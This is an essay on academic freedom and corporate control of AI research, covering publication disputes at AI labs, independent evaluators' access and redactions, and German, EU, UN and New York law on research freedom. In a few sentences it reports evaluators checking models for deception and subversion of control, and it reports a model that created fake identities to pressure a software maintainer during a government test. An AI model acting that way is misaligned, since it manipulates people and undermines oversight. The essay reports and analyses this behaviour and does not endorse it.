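*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers an economic theory of why companies direct their scientists. It defines academia by one feature, the scientist's right to decide what to work on and how. In the paper's model, a company can't credibly promise that right because, once the work has started, the owner will always earn more by directing it, for instance by buying equipment that suits only the experiment the owner wants.

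In the model, an idea, such as a possible drug, goes through a series of stages. If every stage succeeds, the result is a product worth V. At each stage the scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that may interest him more but does nothing for the product. Nobody knows beforehand which he will prefer, but the chance that it will be the practical one is α. He could earn R in another profession, and he would want R plus an extra z if he were certain to get the work he likes less.

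A university lets him choose, so it can hire him for R:

wₐ = R

A company always assigns the practical work, which he will dislike with probability 1 − α, so he asks for a premium:

wₚ = R + (1 − α)z

With one stage to go and one scientist on the job, the expected gains are:

- company: pV − wₚ
- university: αpV − wₐ

The company does better only if pV > z, that is, if the expected value of success exceeds what the scientist would charge to do work he dislikes.

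Suppose that R is $100,000, z is $300,000 and α is 0.9. The company has to pay $100,000 + 0.1 × $300,000, or $130,000. Suppose also that each stage succeeds half the time and that the product is worth $1 million. At the last stage the company expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $130,000 = $370,000. The university expects 0.9 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $350,000, so the company should do the work.

One stage earlier, success is worth $370,000 because another uncertain stage lies ahead. The company expects 0.5 × $370,000 − $130,000 = $55,000, and the university expects 0.9 × 0.5 × $370,000 − $100,000 = $66,500. The university should do this stage, since the $30,000 it saves in wages outweighs the one-in-ten chance that the scientist will work on something else.

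A premium of that size is realistic for some scientists. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern, who compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and found that pay differed by roughly 20–30% depending on whether the job offered freedom to choose research or encouragement to publish it. AI companies pay much larger premiums over university salaries, but that probably reflects a shortage of experts more than compensation for lost freedom.

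In the model, it never makes sense to move research from companies to academia. Moving research into companies too early can mean fewer discoveries as well as wasted money. In one of the paper's examples, universities should do the first three of eight stages. If companies take over after the first stage, they hire few scientists for the early stages, when a product is still unlikely, and the chance of getting a product falls from 7.8% to 4.4%. The example exaggerates the effect by setting academic wages at zero. Companies may also ignore a promising basic project because it wouldn't pay at company wages, even when it would at academic ones.

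In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues applied these ideas to mouse genetics and predicted that private researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents. Fiona Murray and others later found that property rights over genetically engineered mice deterred exploratory work.

In the model, companies do better than universities at the later stages of research because they can tell researchers what to do. But academic freedom rules out that control, and companies pay their researchers a premium to give up that freedom. The model also has a large gap because it counts only economic value, which leaves out research whose main result is that a product is dangerous.

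### What company researchers study

Published papers give some idea of how this control works in AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, the team identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. It also searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest high-risk uses and harms, such as medical settings, misinformation and persuasion. If a paper came from several institutions, each received a share of the credit.

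High-risk topics were the subject of 67 of the companies' papers (4%) and 217 of the universities' (6%). The gap is small overall but larger on some topics. The companies published eight papers on misinformation, while the universities published 53. On hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies, the companies published 24 papers, nearly as many as the universities' 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Without the papers on accuracy, the high-risk share falls to about 3% for the companies and a little over 5% for the universities. Inaccurate answers drive customers away, so companies have a commercial reason to study them, while misinformation mostly hurts people who aren't customers.

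The same data are somewhat favorable to the companies, since about 16% of their papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. Much of this work involved aligning or testing a model before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute that emphasis partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief, common in the field, that the gravest danger is a model acting on its own. The second explanation doesn't fit the case against the labs very well. A researcher who studies loss of control because she thinks it matters most is choosing her topic as a free scholar would, and a count of papers can't show whether she or her manager chose it.

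Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, came closer to separating them. At leading AI conferences, papers with a company's involvement averaged 115 citations and papers without it averaged 38, mostly because companies hire strong researchers. To remove that effect, Yue studied 77,847 papers by 3,965 AI researchers who held university and company posts at the same time. He compared the papers each person wrote with a company team to those the same person wrote with a university team.

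After adjusting for differences between fields, the company papers still received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the statistical method. Papers with company involvement were also 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%. The advantage was larger at companies that published more research, which Yue used as a measure of resources. One of his examples is Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 work at Google on distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the basic idea nearly a decade earlier, but Hinton's team had Google's computers and its speech and image data. A conference rejected the paper, but it went on to receive more than 14,000 citations.

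The researchers were also more likely to work on engineering and language processing with their company teams, and less likely to work on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics. Yue describes this as a trade-off between resources and constraints, and thinks that in AI the resources have usually outweighed them.

This is the best quantitative evidence on the companies' side. If the public interest in research lies in influential papers, company control has done little harm and may have done some good. But Yue could count only the papers that companies allowed to appear, which leaves out any citations that blocked papers would have earned. The researchers he studied also had university posts where they could do work their company didn't want. Most employees of AI labs have no such post. His draft dates from October 2023, before some of the labs tightened their publishing rules.

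### Papers that companies held back

The best-known dispute over publication review happened at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics, had written a paper with colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb the prejudices in their training text, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for understanding. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

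Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on reducing these harms, and that Gebru had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, when the company required two weeks. Her colleagues answered that reviewers often approved papers submitted that late. An academic referee might also have complained about missing research, but couldn't have ended an author's employment. Bender, as a professor, didn't need Google's permission to sign the paper. The conference's referees accepted it, and it appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

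Later in December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a further review for papers on "sensitive topics", such as analysing faces or sorting people by race. A manager had told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The standards of an academic discipline would require them to report their findings in whatever tone the findings deserved.

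Competition has since become another reason to hold papers back. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month delay on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required more people to approve them. Researchers also said it was hard to publish results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. One employee said the company had stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

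The figures in Strauss and colleagues partly fit the report. Between 2023 and 2024, publication seems to have declined across the institutions they studied, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that another cause was DeepMind's change from a pure research lab into the home of the Gemini product, since scientists who are building a product write fewer papers even if nobody stops them.

At OpenAI, the disputes have been about policy and economics. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024. He thought some review of employees' publications was reasonable but found it too hard to publish on all the subjects that mattered to him. In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as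 an advocate for the company. People close to the team said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI disputed this and said it had expanded its economic research.

Much of this evidence comes from former or anonymous employees, and the companies contest parts of it. Outsiders also don't know how many papers the companies block. But nobody disputes that the companies can block them. For the reciprocity argument, that power matters more than how often managers use it, because a researcher who knows her employer can stop a paper may never start the study.

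### What outside evaluators may publish

A lab that won't let its staff publish freely could still open its results to criticism by letting outsiders examine them, and several labs have begun to do so. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all its safety evidence public, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see that evidence and give the public their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

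The first big test of these terms came on November 5 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

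Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts among the missing items. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

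Anthropic also influenced which questions METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Tenure exists largely so that professors can criticise their universities without that worry.

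A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter on December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the MPs the full report or the missing information, calling it highly commercially sensitive. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and describes the decision as a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing. The answer is candid, but it concedes the point on which the reciprocity argument depends, because other experts can't test METR's conclusion as they would test a journal article's.

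METR does publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think "the report adequately supports its conclusion", partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. In a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. This time METR could describe every redaction that affected its conclusions. In this respect it is freer than Anthropic's own researchers, who have no comparable right to tell the public that the company removed something from their work.

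OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

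Sam Altman pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the company's new safety programme falls far short of that pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but still welcomes the programme, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to let evaluators in.

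More access might not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Financial auditors can report in confidence because accountants agree on how to judge a company's accounts. Safety researchers are still developing comparable standards, and they need to see one another's evidence to do so. Private evaluation can therefore make a lab more accountable without replacing the open criticism that a university's claim to autonomy depends on.

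### Secrecy at universities

A company's lawyers would reply, with good examples, that universities break the bargain too. In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, a popular thyroid drug, with cheaper versions. The manufacturer paid for the study under a contract that let her publish only with its written consent. She found that the cheaper drugs worked just as well. A leading medical journal was about to print her paper in January 1995 when the manufacturer threatened to sue. The university would not defend her, so she withdrew the paper, which did not appear until 1997.

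Milder restrictions are common. In a survey David Blumenthal and colleagues published in 1997, about a fifth of more than 2,000 American life scientists had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for patents, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of results they disliked. Yue cites later research showing that industry sponsorship limits what academics disclose. In AI, Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships with companies typically give researchers very limited access to data and require corporate approval to publish.

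This reply is right about universities but doesn't help the companies much. If a university lets a sponsor veto a study, its claim to autonomy over that study should be weaker, and the same reasoning applies to a lab. But an AI lab's veto covers everything its employees do at work, while Dong's sponsor controlled one project, and she could study other drugs or decline the next contract. Many universities also refuse to give sponsors a veto and allow them only a short period to look for confidential information or inventions to patent.

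The companies can also point out that they publish a good deal. The five companies that Strauss and colleagues studied produced the equivalent of 1,527 papers in just over five years, and those papers received more citations in total than the six universities' 3,578. Some of what labs publish is embarrassing to them. Bot Mutiny notes Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer during a British government test. Disclosures like this are valuable, and a regulator should not discourage them. But the company decides each time whether to make them, and its researchers have no right to insist.

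### Secrecy for safety

Some secrecy protects the public, which is the hardest point for the labs' critics to answer. A detailed account of how a model helps people make a virus could be excellent science but too dangerous to publish. A lab that blocked such a paper would be acting responsibly, and the decision should not count against it.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is withholding information for safety reasons or commercial ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Anthropic's explanation for the METR redactions is ambiguous in the same way. Information that could speed up other developers is valuable to a competitor and might also make an AI race more dangerous, so both motives may well be sincere.

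Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011, when two university teams made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. An advisory board to the US government, made up mostly of scientists, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. The researchers revised their papers and explained them to the board, which changed its recommendation in March 2012, and both papers appeared that year. Many people on both sides of the debate disagreed with the board, but its members did not work for the researchers' employers, and the researchers could argue with them.

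A lab could accept a similar process, in which independent scientists decide which safety findings are too dangerous to publish. Secrecy would then no longer show that the company controlled its researchers' results. At present the company usually decides for itself, and METR may say only that something is missing.

### How four kinds of laboratory compare

Bell Labs is the companies' best precedent, though it did not give its scientists a professor's freedom either. Its parent company, AT&T, held a regulated telephone monopoly and could afford research that had no planned product. Yue credits the lab with information theory, the Unix operating system and the discovery of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. But the lab kept the transistor secret for about six months, until June 1948, while it prepared patents. It also built a working answering machine in the 1930s, but the historian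 Mark Clark found that AT&T suppressed the technology because managers feared people would use the telephone less if someone might record them.

The table describes typical arrangements in the United States, and individual institutions vary. The second column assumes a contract like Dong's.

| | University department | University lab under a restrictive industry contract | Bell Labs in its best decades | Current corporate AI lab |
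|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Topic choice** | Professors choose, within the limits of their grants | The sponsor sets the question for the funded project; professors choose their other work | Managers chose the broad fields; many scientists chose problems within them | Managers set priorities, and research often serves the next product; some researchers have more latitude |
| **Publication** | Authors decide | The sponsor can delay or block results from the project | Usually allowed after a patent review; AT&T suppressed some work | The company can approve, delay, change or block papers |
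| **Job security** | Tenure for senior professors; little for junior and temporary staff | Tenure still protects senior professors, but project staff depend on the sponsor's money | Stable careers, paid for by a monopoly, but no tenure | Usually none beyond the contract and employment law |
| **Peer review** | Outside experts judge papers, grants and promotions | Outside experts judge whatever the sponsor lets through | Colleagues reviewed work internally, and journals reviewed published papers | Conferences review some papers; the company publishes others itself; outside evaluators work under redaction terms |

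## European and international law on freedom of science in companies

American courts developed academic freedom for universities, so a company claiming it in the United States has to show that it resembles a university. Many European constitutions protect scientific research no matter who does it, a right known as freedom of science. The idea goes back at least to the Frankfurt constitution of 1849, which never took effect but declared science and its teaching free. Austria adopted the same words in 1867. A company can claim this right fairly easily, because it mainly has to show that it does research. But governments can limit the right. A leading German case on such limits concerned a new technology whose dangers nobody could yet measure.

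### The German right to do science

Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law, its 1949 constitution, provides that "arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free", but doesn't say who holds this freedom. In 1973, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge by several hundred academics to a Lower Saxony law that gave students and junior staff a large share of the votes on university committees. The Court held that anyone who does scientific work may resist state interference in how they gain and pass on knowledge. It also held that the state must organise its universities so that this freedom is protected within them. Professors therefore had to have at least half the votes on teaching and a deciding say on research and appointments.

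The Court defined science as anything that is, in content and form, a serious and planned attempt to find the truth. It described research as intellectual work that seeks new knowledge in a methodical, systematic and verifiable way. Both a retired engineer with a telescope and a team at an AI company could meet that definition.

In a 1994 case about a revisionist book on who was to blame for the Second World War, the Court kept the threshold for protection low, holding that judges may not deny it because a work's methods are poor or its conclusions wrong. But a work is not science if it merely gives a fixed opinion the appearance of research. One sign is that the author systematically leaves out facts, sources and results that count against the conclusion, a test the tobacco industry's paid research might well have failed.

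Companies can claim freedom of science through Article 19(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which extends basic rights to domestic legal persons "to the extent that the nature of such rights permits". This condition excludes a right such as marriage but allows freedom of science, because companies can run experiments. German lawyers generally accept that private research bodies hold the right. The Max Planck Society, whose institutes do much of the country's basic research, is legally a private association. Public universities also hold the right even though they are part of the state, so they avoid the difficulty Michigan's universities had in resisting their own state's constitution.

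The word "domestic" is a bigger obstacle for the leading AI labs. In 2011 the Constitutional Court extended basic rights to companies from other EU countries, in a case brought by an Italian furniture maker. Companies from outside the EU can still claim only procedural rights, such as a fair hearing. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU since the UK left in 2020. Each would probably have to sue through a European subsidiary, and a court would ask where that subsidiary is actually run and whether it does its own research.

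### Secrecy and orders from the employer

Most German commentators think Article 5(3) covers industrial research, because the Constitutional Court defines science by how the work is done, whoever pays for it. The Court does not appear to have ruled on a company's own claim to freedom of science against a safety regulator, so support for such a claim comes mainly from scholarship.

A company has good reason to want its work classified as science. Article 5 of the German Basic Law lets general laws limit ordinary speech, and the articles on property and occupation also let legislators set limits, but there is no such clause for freedom of science. That freedom covers choosing the question and method, evaluating the results and publishing them. Making and selling a product fall under the weaker economic rights. A training run can be both research and production, and German courts have not had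 to decide which part prevails.

Secrecy is the more contested issue. Some scholars think science is by nature a public conversation, which excludes findings nobody else may see. They can cite the word "verifiable" in the 1973 judgment. The more common view is that a result is verifiable if the records would let a competent outsider repeat the work, even if none has had the chance. This seems the better reading, because if secrecy alone disqualified research, the Wisconsin scientists who kept their unfinished monkey studies from Dow Chemical would have lost protection when they needed it.

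German law treats the choice not to publish as part of a scholar's freedom. Since 2002 the statute on employees' inventions has let a university researcher keep an invention to herself if she doesn't want to publish it. The same statute requires an industrial researcher to report her invention to her employer, who can claim it and may keep it as a trade secret. So the argument that not publishing is a scientific freedom supports a professor better than a company that stops its staff from publishing.

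An employer's direction does not usually take work outside the definition either. Scientists on commissioned projects have always worked on other people's questions, and a company that holds the right itself can choose what to ask. The work may no longer qualify if managers also choose the answer. Under the 1994 test, a company that made its researchers drop every unfavourable result would be producing something that only looked like science. Google's request for a "positive tone" does not go that far, though it is a step towards choosing the answer.

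Researchers gain less from these protections than companies do. Like the US Constitution, the Basic Law binds the state. It affects private employers only indirectly, when judges consider basic rights when applying ordinary law. In the 1980s, doctors at the German branch of the drug maker Beecham refused to work on a treatment for nausea because armies might use it to keep soldiers functioning after a nuclear attack. The company dismissed them. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court held that an employer must consider an employee's conscience when it assigns work, and sent the case back to a lower court. The decision rested on freedom of conscience and did not give employees a right to choose a different project. An employer with no other suitable work could still end the contract.

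A German company could thus hold freedom of science while denying most of it to its own researchers. The reciprocity argument against American labs has no firm basis in the German definition. It could still matter when a court weighs the value of research against a danger, because the court might give less weight to findings that the public will never see.

### Genetic engineering and unproven risk

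Article 5(3) contains no limitation clause, but the rest of the constitution limits the right. The Constitutional Court established this in 1971, in a case about the novel *Mephisto* and the parallel freedom of art. Legislators who want to restrict science must point to another constitutional value, such as life or health, and not just to convenience or a general public interest. They must then find a balance that preserves as much as possible of both that value and the freedom of science.

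In 1978 the Court narrowly interpreted and upheld a Hesse law with a reporting duty similar to those that now apply to AI developers. The law told university researchers to bear in mind the social consequences of their work and to inform a university body if they learned of results that could seriously endanger life, health or peaceful coexistence when used irresponsibly. However, the researchers reported to colleagues in the university, while California's law requires AI developers to report incidents to the state.

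The more important precedent is the Court's judgment of 24 November 2010 on the Genetic Engineering Act. Saxony-Anhalt, a state with a large plant-genetics institute, had challenged several parts of the act:

- A public register showed where people were growing or testing genetically modified crops, down to the plot of land.
- Those who handled the crops had to take precautions against their spread.
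- If modified plants contaminated a neighbour's harvest so that he could not sell it as intended, the grower might owe compensation without being at fault. If several growers could have been the source and nobody could tell which, each was responsible.

Saxony-Anhalt objected that these rules deterred research as well as farming. A public map of test plots could also help the vandals who had been destroying them. The Court accepted that the rules restricted scientists who ran field trials, but it upheld all the rules.

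The judges' reasons matter more for AI than the rules do. The restrictions protected life and health, the environment, and the property and livelihoods of other farmers, all of which have a basis in the constitution. Article 20a also obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. The judges wrote that genetic engineering intervenes in the elementary structures of life and that its consequences may be hard or impossible to reverse. Because scientists had not settled the long-term effects, the legislature had a special duty of care and could act without empirical proof that the crops were dangerous.

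A government that wanted to regulate frontier AI could similarly argue that researchers disagree about the danger, that some possible harms are irreversible, and that proof might come only after an accident. Article 20a would support this argument less, since it concerns the environment and animals, but the constitution separately protects life and health.

The comparison is limited because Saxony-Anhalt unsuccessfully challenged a register, a duty of care and liability rules, all of which allowed field trials to continue. A ban on a line of research would restrict scientific freedom far more and would need a correspondingly stronger justification. The judgment allows legislators to act on a plausible risk while the evidence is incomplete, but not to invent one.

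### The EU Charter and the university that left Budapest

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, protects scientific research and academic freedom in separate sentences. Under the first, research "shall be free of constraint", and under the second, academic freedom "shall be respected". A company would rely on the first sentence, which does not mention universities. Article 52 allows limits on Charter rights if they are set by law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are proportionate to a genuine public interest or to the protection of other people's rights. This standard is easier for a legislator to meet than the German one, because the public interest need not have a basis in the constitution.

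The Charter always binds EU institutions, so a company could use Article 13 to challenge the EU's AI Act, although the act already exempts some research. The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. *Promoting and protecting the freedom of scientific research as a core value* (2025), a Council of the European Union background note for national research officials, gives this limit as the reason the EU has no harmonised framework that protects research freedom consistently.

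The EU Court of Justice gave its fullest account of Article 13 in *Commission v Hungary* (2020). In 2017 Hungary had changed its law so that universities from outside the European Economic Area could operate there only if their home country had an agreement with Hungary and they also taught students in that home country. Central European University was accredited by New York State but taught nobody there. It moved most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna in 2019.

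The European Commission sued, and the Court ruled against Hungary. The Charter applied because Hungary was restricting trade in educational services, which EU law and a world trade agreement both cover. Hungary argued that it was preventing deception and protecting public order, but it did not show a genuine and serious threat of deception or public disorder. The Court held that academic freedom has an "institutional and organisational dimension", since teaching and research depend on an organisation to support them. Hungary had violated Article 13 by threatening that organisation.

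The EU's highest court thus relied on a university's academic freedom to rule against a national statute, which the US Supreme Court does not appear to have done. The university was private, so being private does not rule out protection. But the Court based its account of the institutional side of academic freedom on international texts about higher education, and a company would have to persuade it to apply that reasoning to a business.

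The Court also found that Hungary had violated the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the Charter protects. A company can invoke that freedom without describing itself as a scholarly institution, but EU judges allow wide limits on it, so a lab might want to also invoke freedom of science.

### The United Nations on researchers and precaution

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. A committee of eighteen independent experts monitors the treaty, and its General Comment 25 (2020) sets out what the freedom includes. The committee's comments are authoritative guidance but do not bind courts.

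The committee says researchers should be protected from undue influence on their independent judgment and able to define the aims and methods of their work. They should be free to share their results, question the ethics of a project, and withdraw from it on grounds of conscience, as the Beecham doctors tried to do. They should also be able to set up autonomous research institutions. OpenAI could say that it began as roughly that kind of institution, a nonprofit laboratory, in 2015, but it would be harder to say that its researchers now define its aims.

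Nothing in this list clearly gives the right to a company. In 2005 the committee considered a related right in the same article of the treaty, authors' right to protection of their interests in their work. It concluded that companies may own intellectual property but that their ownership is not protected as a human right. It might well take the same view of corporate research.

General Comment 25 also endorses precaution. Where an action may cause unacceptable harm to the public or the environment, states should act to avoid or reduce that harm even without full scientific certainty. Harm is unacceptable if, for example, it threatens human life or health, or is serious and effectively irreversible. The committee adds that precaution should not obstruct scientific progress, and recommends impact assessments to identify risks early. The comment mentions artificial intelligence by name and calls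 on states to require human-rights due diligence from large technology companies. If a lab cited the comment against a safety rule, the government could draw some of its best arguments from the same text.

### The European Research Area Act

On 2 December 2026 the European Commission proposed the European Research Area Act (ERA Act), a regulation to help researchers, knowledge and technology move freely within the EU. It would also set detailed rules on freedom of research. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act*, adopted in March, had called for a separate law on research freedom with its own legal basis, but the Commission put the safeguards in the ERA Act itself. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can now begin to discuss the proposal, according to *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a statement by EU-LIFE, an alliance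 of research institutes.

Universities had pressed for common rules because national rules differ so much. The Guild (2026), an association of research universities, complained in April that most member states lack a consistent definition of research freedom. It wanted the EU to adopt the definition in the Bonn Declaration, which European research ministers and the Commission endorsed in 2020.

Maassen and Palmowski (2026) write in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom* that the proposed act would let researchers formulate their own questions and develop their own methods, though it would not entitle them to funding for every project. They could reach conclusions that public authorities dislike, and authorities could not require political or ideological approval of research questions. Researchers could also choose how and when to publish, subject to "lawfully agreed" arrangements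 with funders.

The proposal would also protect institutions. States could restrict an institution's autonomy only when the public interest required it. But institutions could not use that autonomy to undermine the research freedom of their own academics. Managers could still open or close a line of research to suit the institution's strategy, provided academics had a meaningful part in the governance procedures for these decisions.

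Byrne and Mertz tied an American university's autonomy to the freedom of its scholars. The ERA Act would turn that idea into a legal duty. It would also address the conflict Justice Stevens left open in his *Ewing* footnote, because an institution could no longer answer a scholar's complaint just by citing its own autonomy.

In an October 2025 note, the Council of the European Union asked national delegates whether these rules should include private research. It listed researchers on any type of contract and research organisations such as universities and public institutes, and then "possibly also private-sector R&D". Neither EU-LIFE nor News.at's *EU will mehr ausländische Talente anlocken* (2026) reports how the Commission answered, so a lab cannot yet assume that it is covered. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, observed in September that no EU law defined "research"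 in its operative provisions, and that the ERA Act would need a definition, possibly one borrowed from a pending reform of data protection law.

If the final act includes companies, it may do them more harm than good. If a lab invoked its autonomy against a regulator, the regulator would probably reply that preventing a serious accident is a public interest. The lab's researchers could also cite the act against their employer. Google DeepMind, for example, might have to explain how a six-month delay on "strategic" papers respects its scientists' freedom to decide when to publish. Managers who cancelled a safety project might have to show that scientists had some say in the decision.

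The exception for funders could weaken these rights considerably. A company is usually both the researcher's employer and the funder, and an employment contract that requires approval before publication appears to be a lawful agreement. Betty Dong's contract with the maker of Synthroid would probably have qualified as one. If the exception covers any contract a researcher signs, the right to publish would give researchers in industry little protection, and it would protect university researchers with commercial sponsors less than it should.

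Enforcement may be another weakness. The Council's note suggested penalties ranging from warnings to temporary ineligibility for funding. ABC Color's *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica y ligar fondos a planes* (2026) reports that the Commission's proposal also makes access to public money depend on gender equality plans. A university that depends on grants would take the threat of losing funding seriously, but a lab funded by investors and subscriptions could ignore it unless the act also gave its researchers a right to sue.

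## How current statutes separate exempt research from regulated development

A lab that qualifies for a research exemption doesn't need a constitutional right to do research, at least while the exemption lasts. Existing exemptions use different criteria. New York exempts universities. The EU exempts AI systems built only for scientific research, whoever builds them, and US export rules exempt research that its authors are free to publish. California has no research exemption and regulates developers by size.

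### New York's exemption for universities

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026) and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

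The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains one must report serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours, and publish basic information about the model when they release it. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in New York.

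The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State from these duties "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public–private consortium that provides computing power to the state's universities. Without the exemption, a large private university could owe the full set of duties, because it takes in far more than $500 million a year. But no university appears to have trained a model large enough for those duties to apply.

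New York's RAISE Act doesn't define the academic research it exempts. A university that sold access to a model would presumably lose the exemption for those sales. A Stanford team whose model operated in New York would not be exempt either, because Stanford is in California. A company's researchers cannot qualify however scientific their work is, and the act doesn't mention companies that work with universities. Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, complained about that omission in an earlier version of the act in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*. The final wording is no clearer.

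Some of the bill's opponents objected to exempting institutions at all. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* reproduces a coalition's objection to the exemption for Empire AI: if these models are inherently dangerous, "then why exempt any of them?" The objection is good, because a model that can help build a weapon is no safer on a university's computers. New York's best answer is probably that the exemption is harmless because universities can't yet afford such models, but that doesn't make it necessary.

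The rules for a university that hands a model to a company are less clear than they used to be. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, imposed the developer's duties on anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, provided the seller kept none of those rights. A university could therefore do the research, and a company that bought all rights to the resulting model would have to comply with the act.

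The 2026 text dropped that clause and defines a developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A company that bought a finished model and left it unchanged may therefore not count as a developer. If the company fine-tuned the model, the act would count the computing power used in the original training run along with the company's own. But the act also refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so the company could argue that the university's share doesn't count. The university might have duties too, because deployment under the act includes making a model available for someone else to use, and a sale is hard to describe as academic research.

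### The AI Alliance's advertisements

The AI Alliance opposed the bill despite the university exemption. Its members include Cornell, Dartmouth, New York University and Carnegie Mellon, as well as Meta, IBM and Intel. In a letter to legislative leaders on June 10, 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) said it represented "academic experts" along with model providers and other developers, and called the bill's obligations unworkable.

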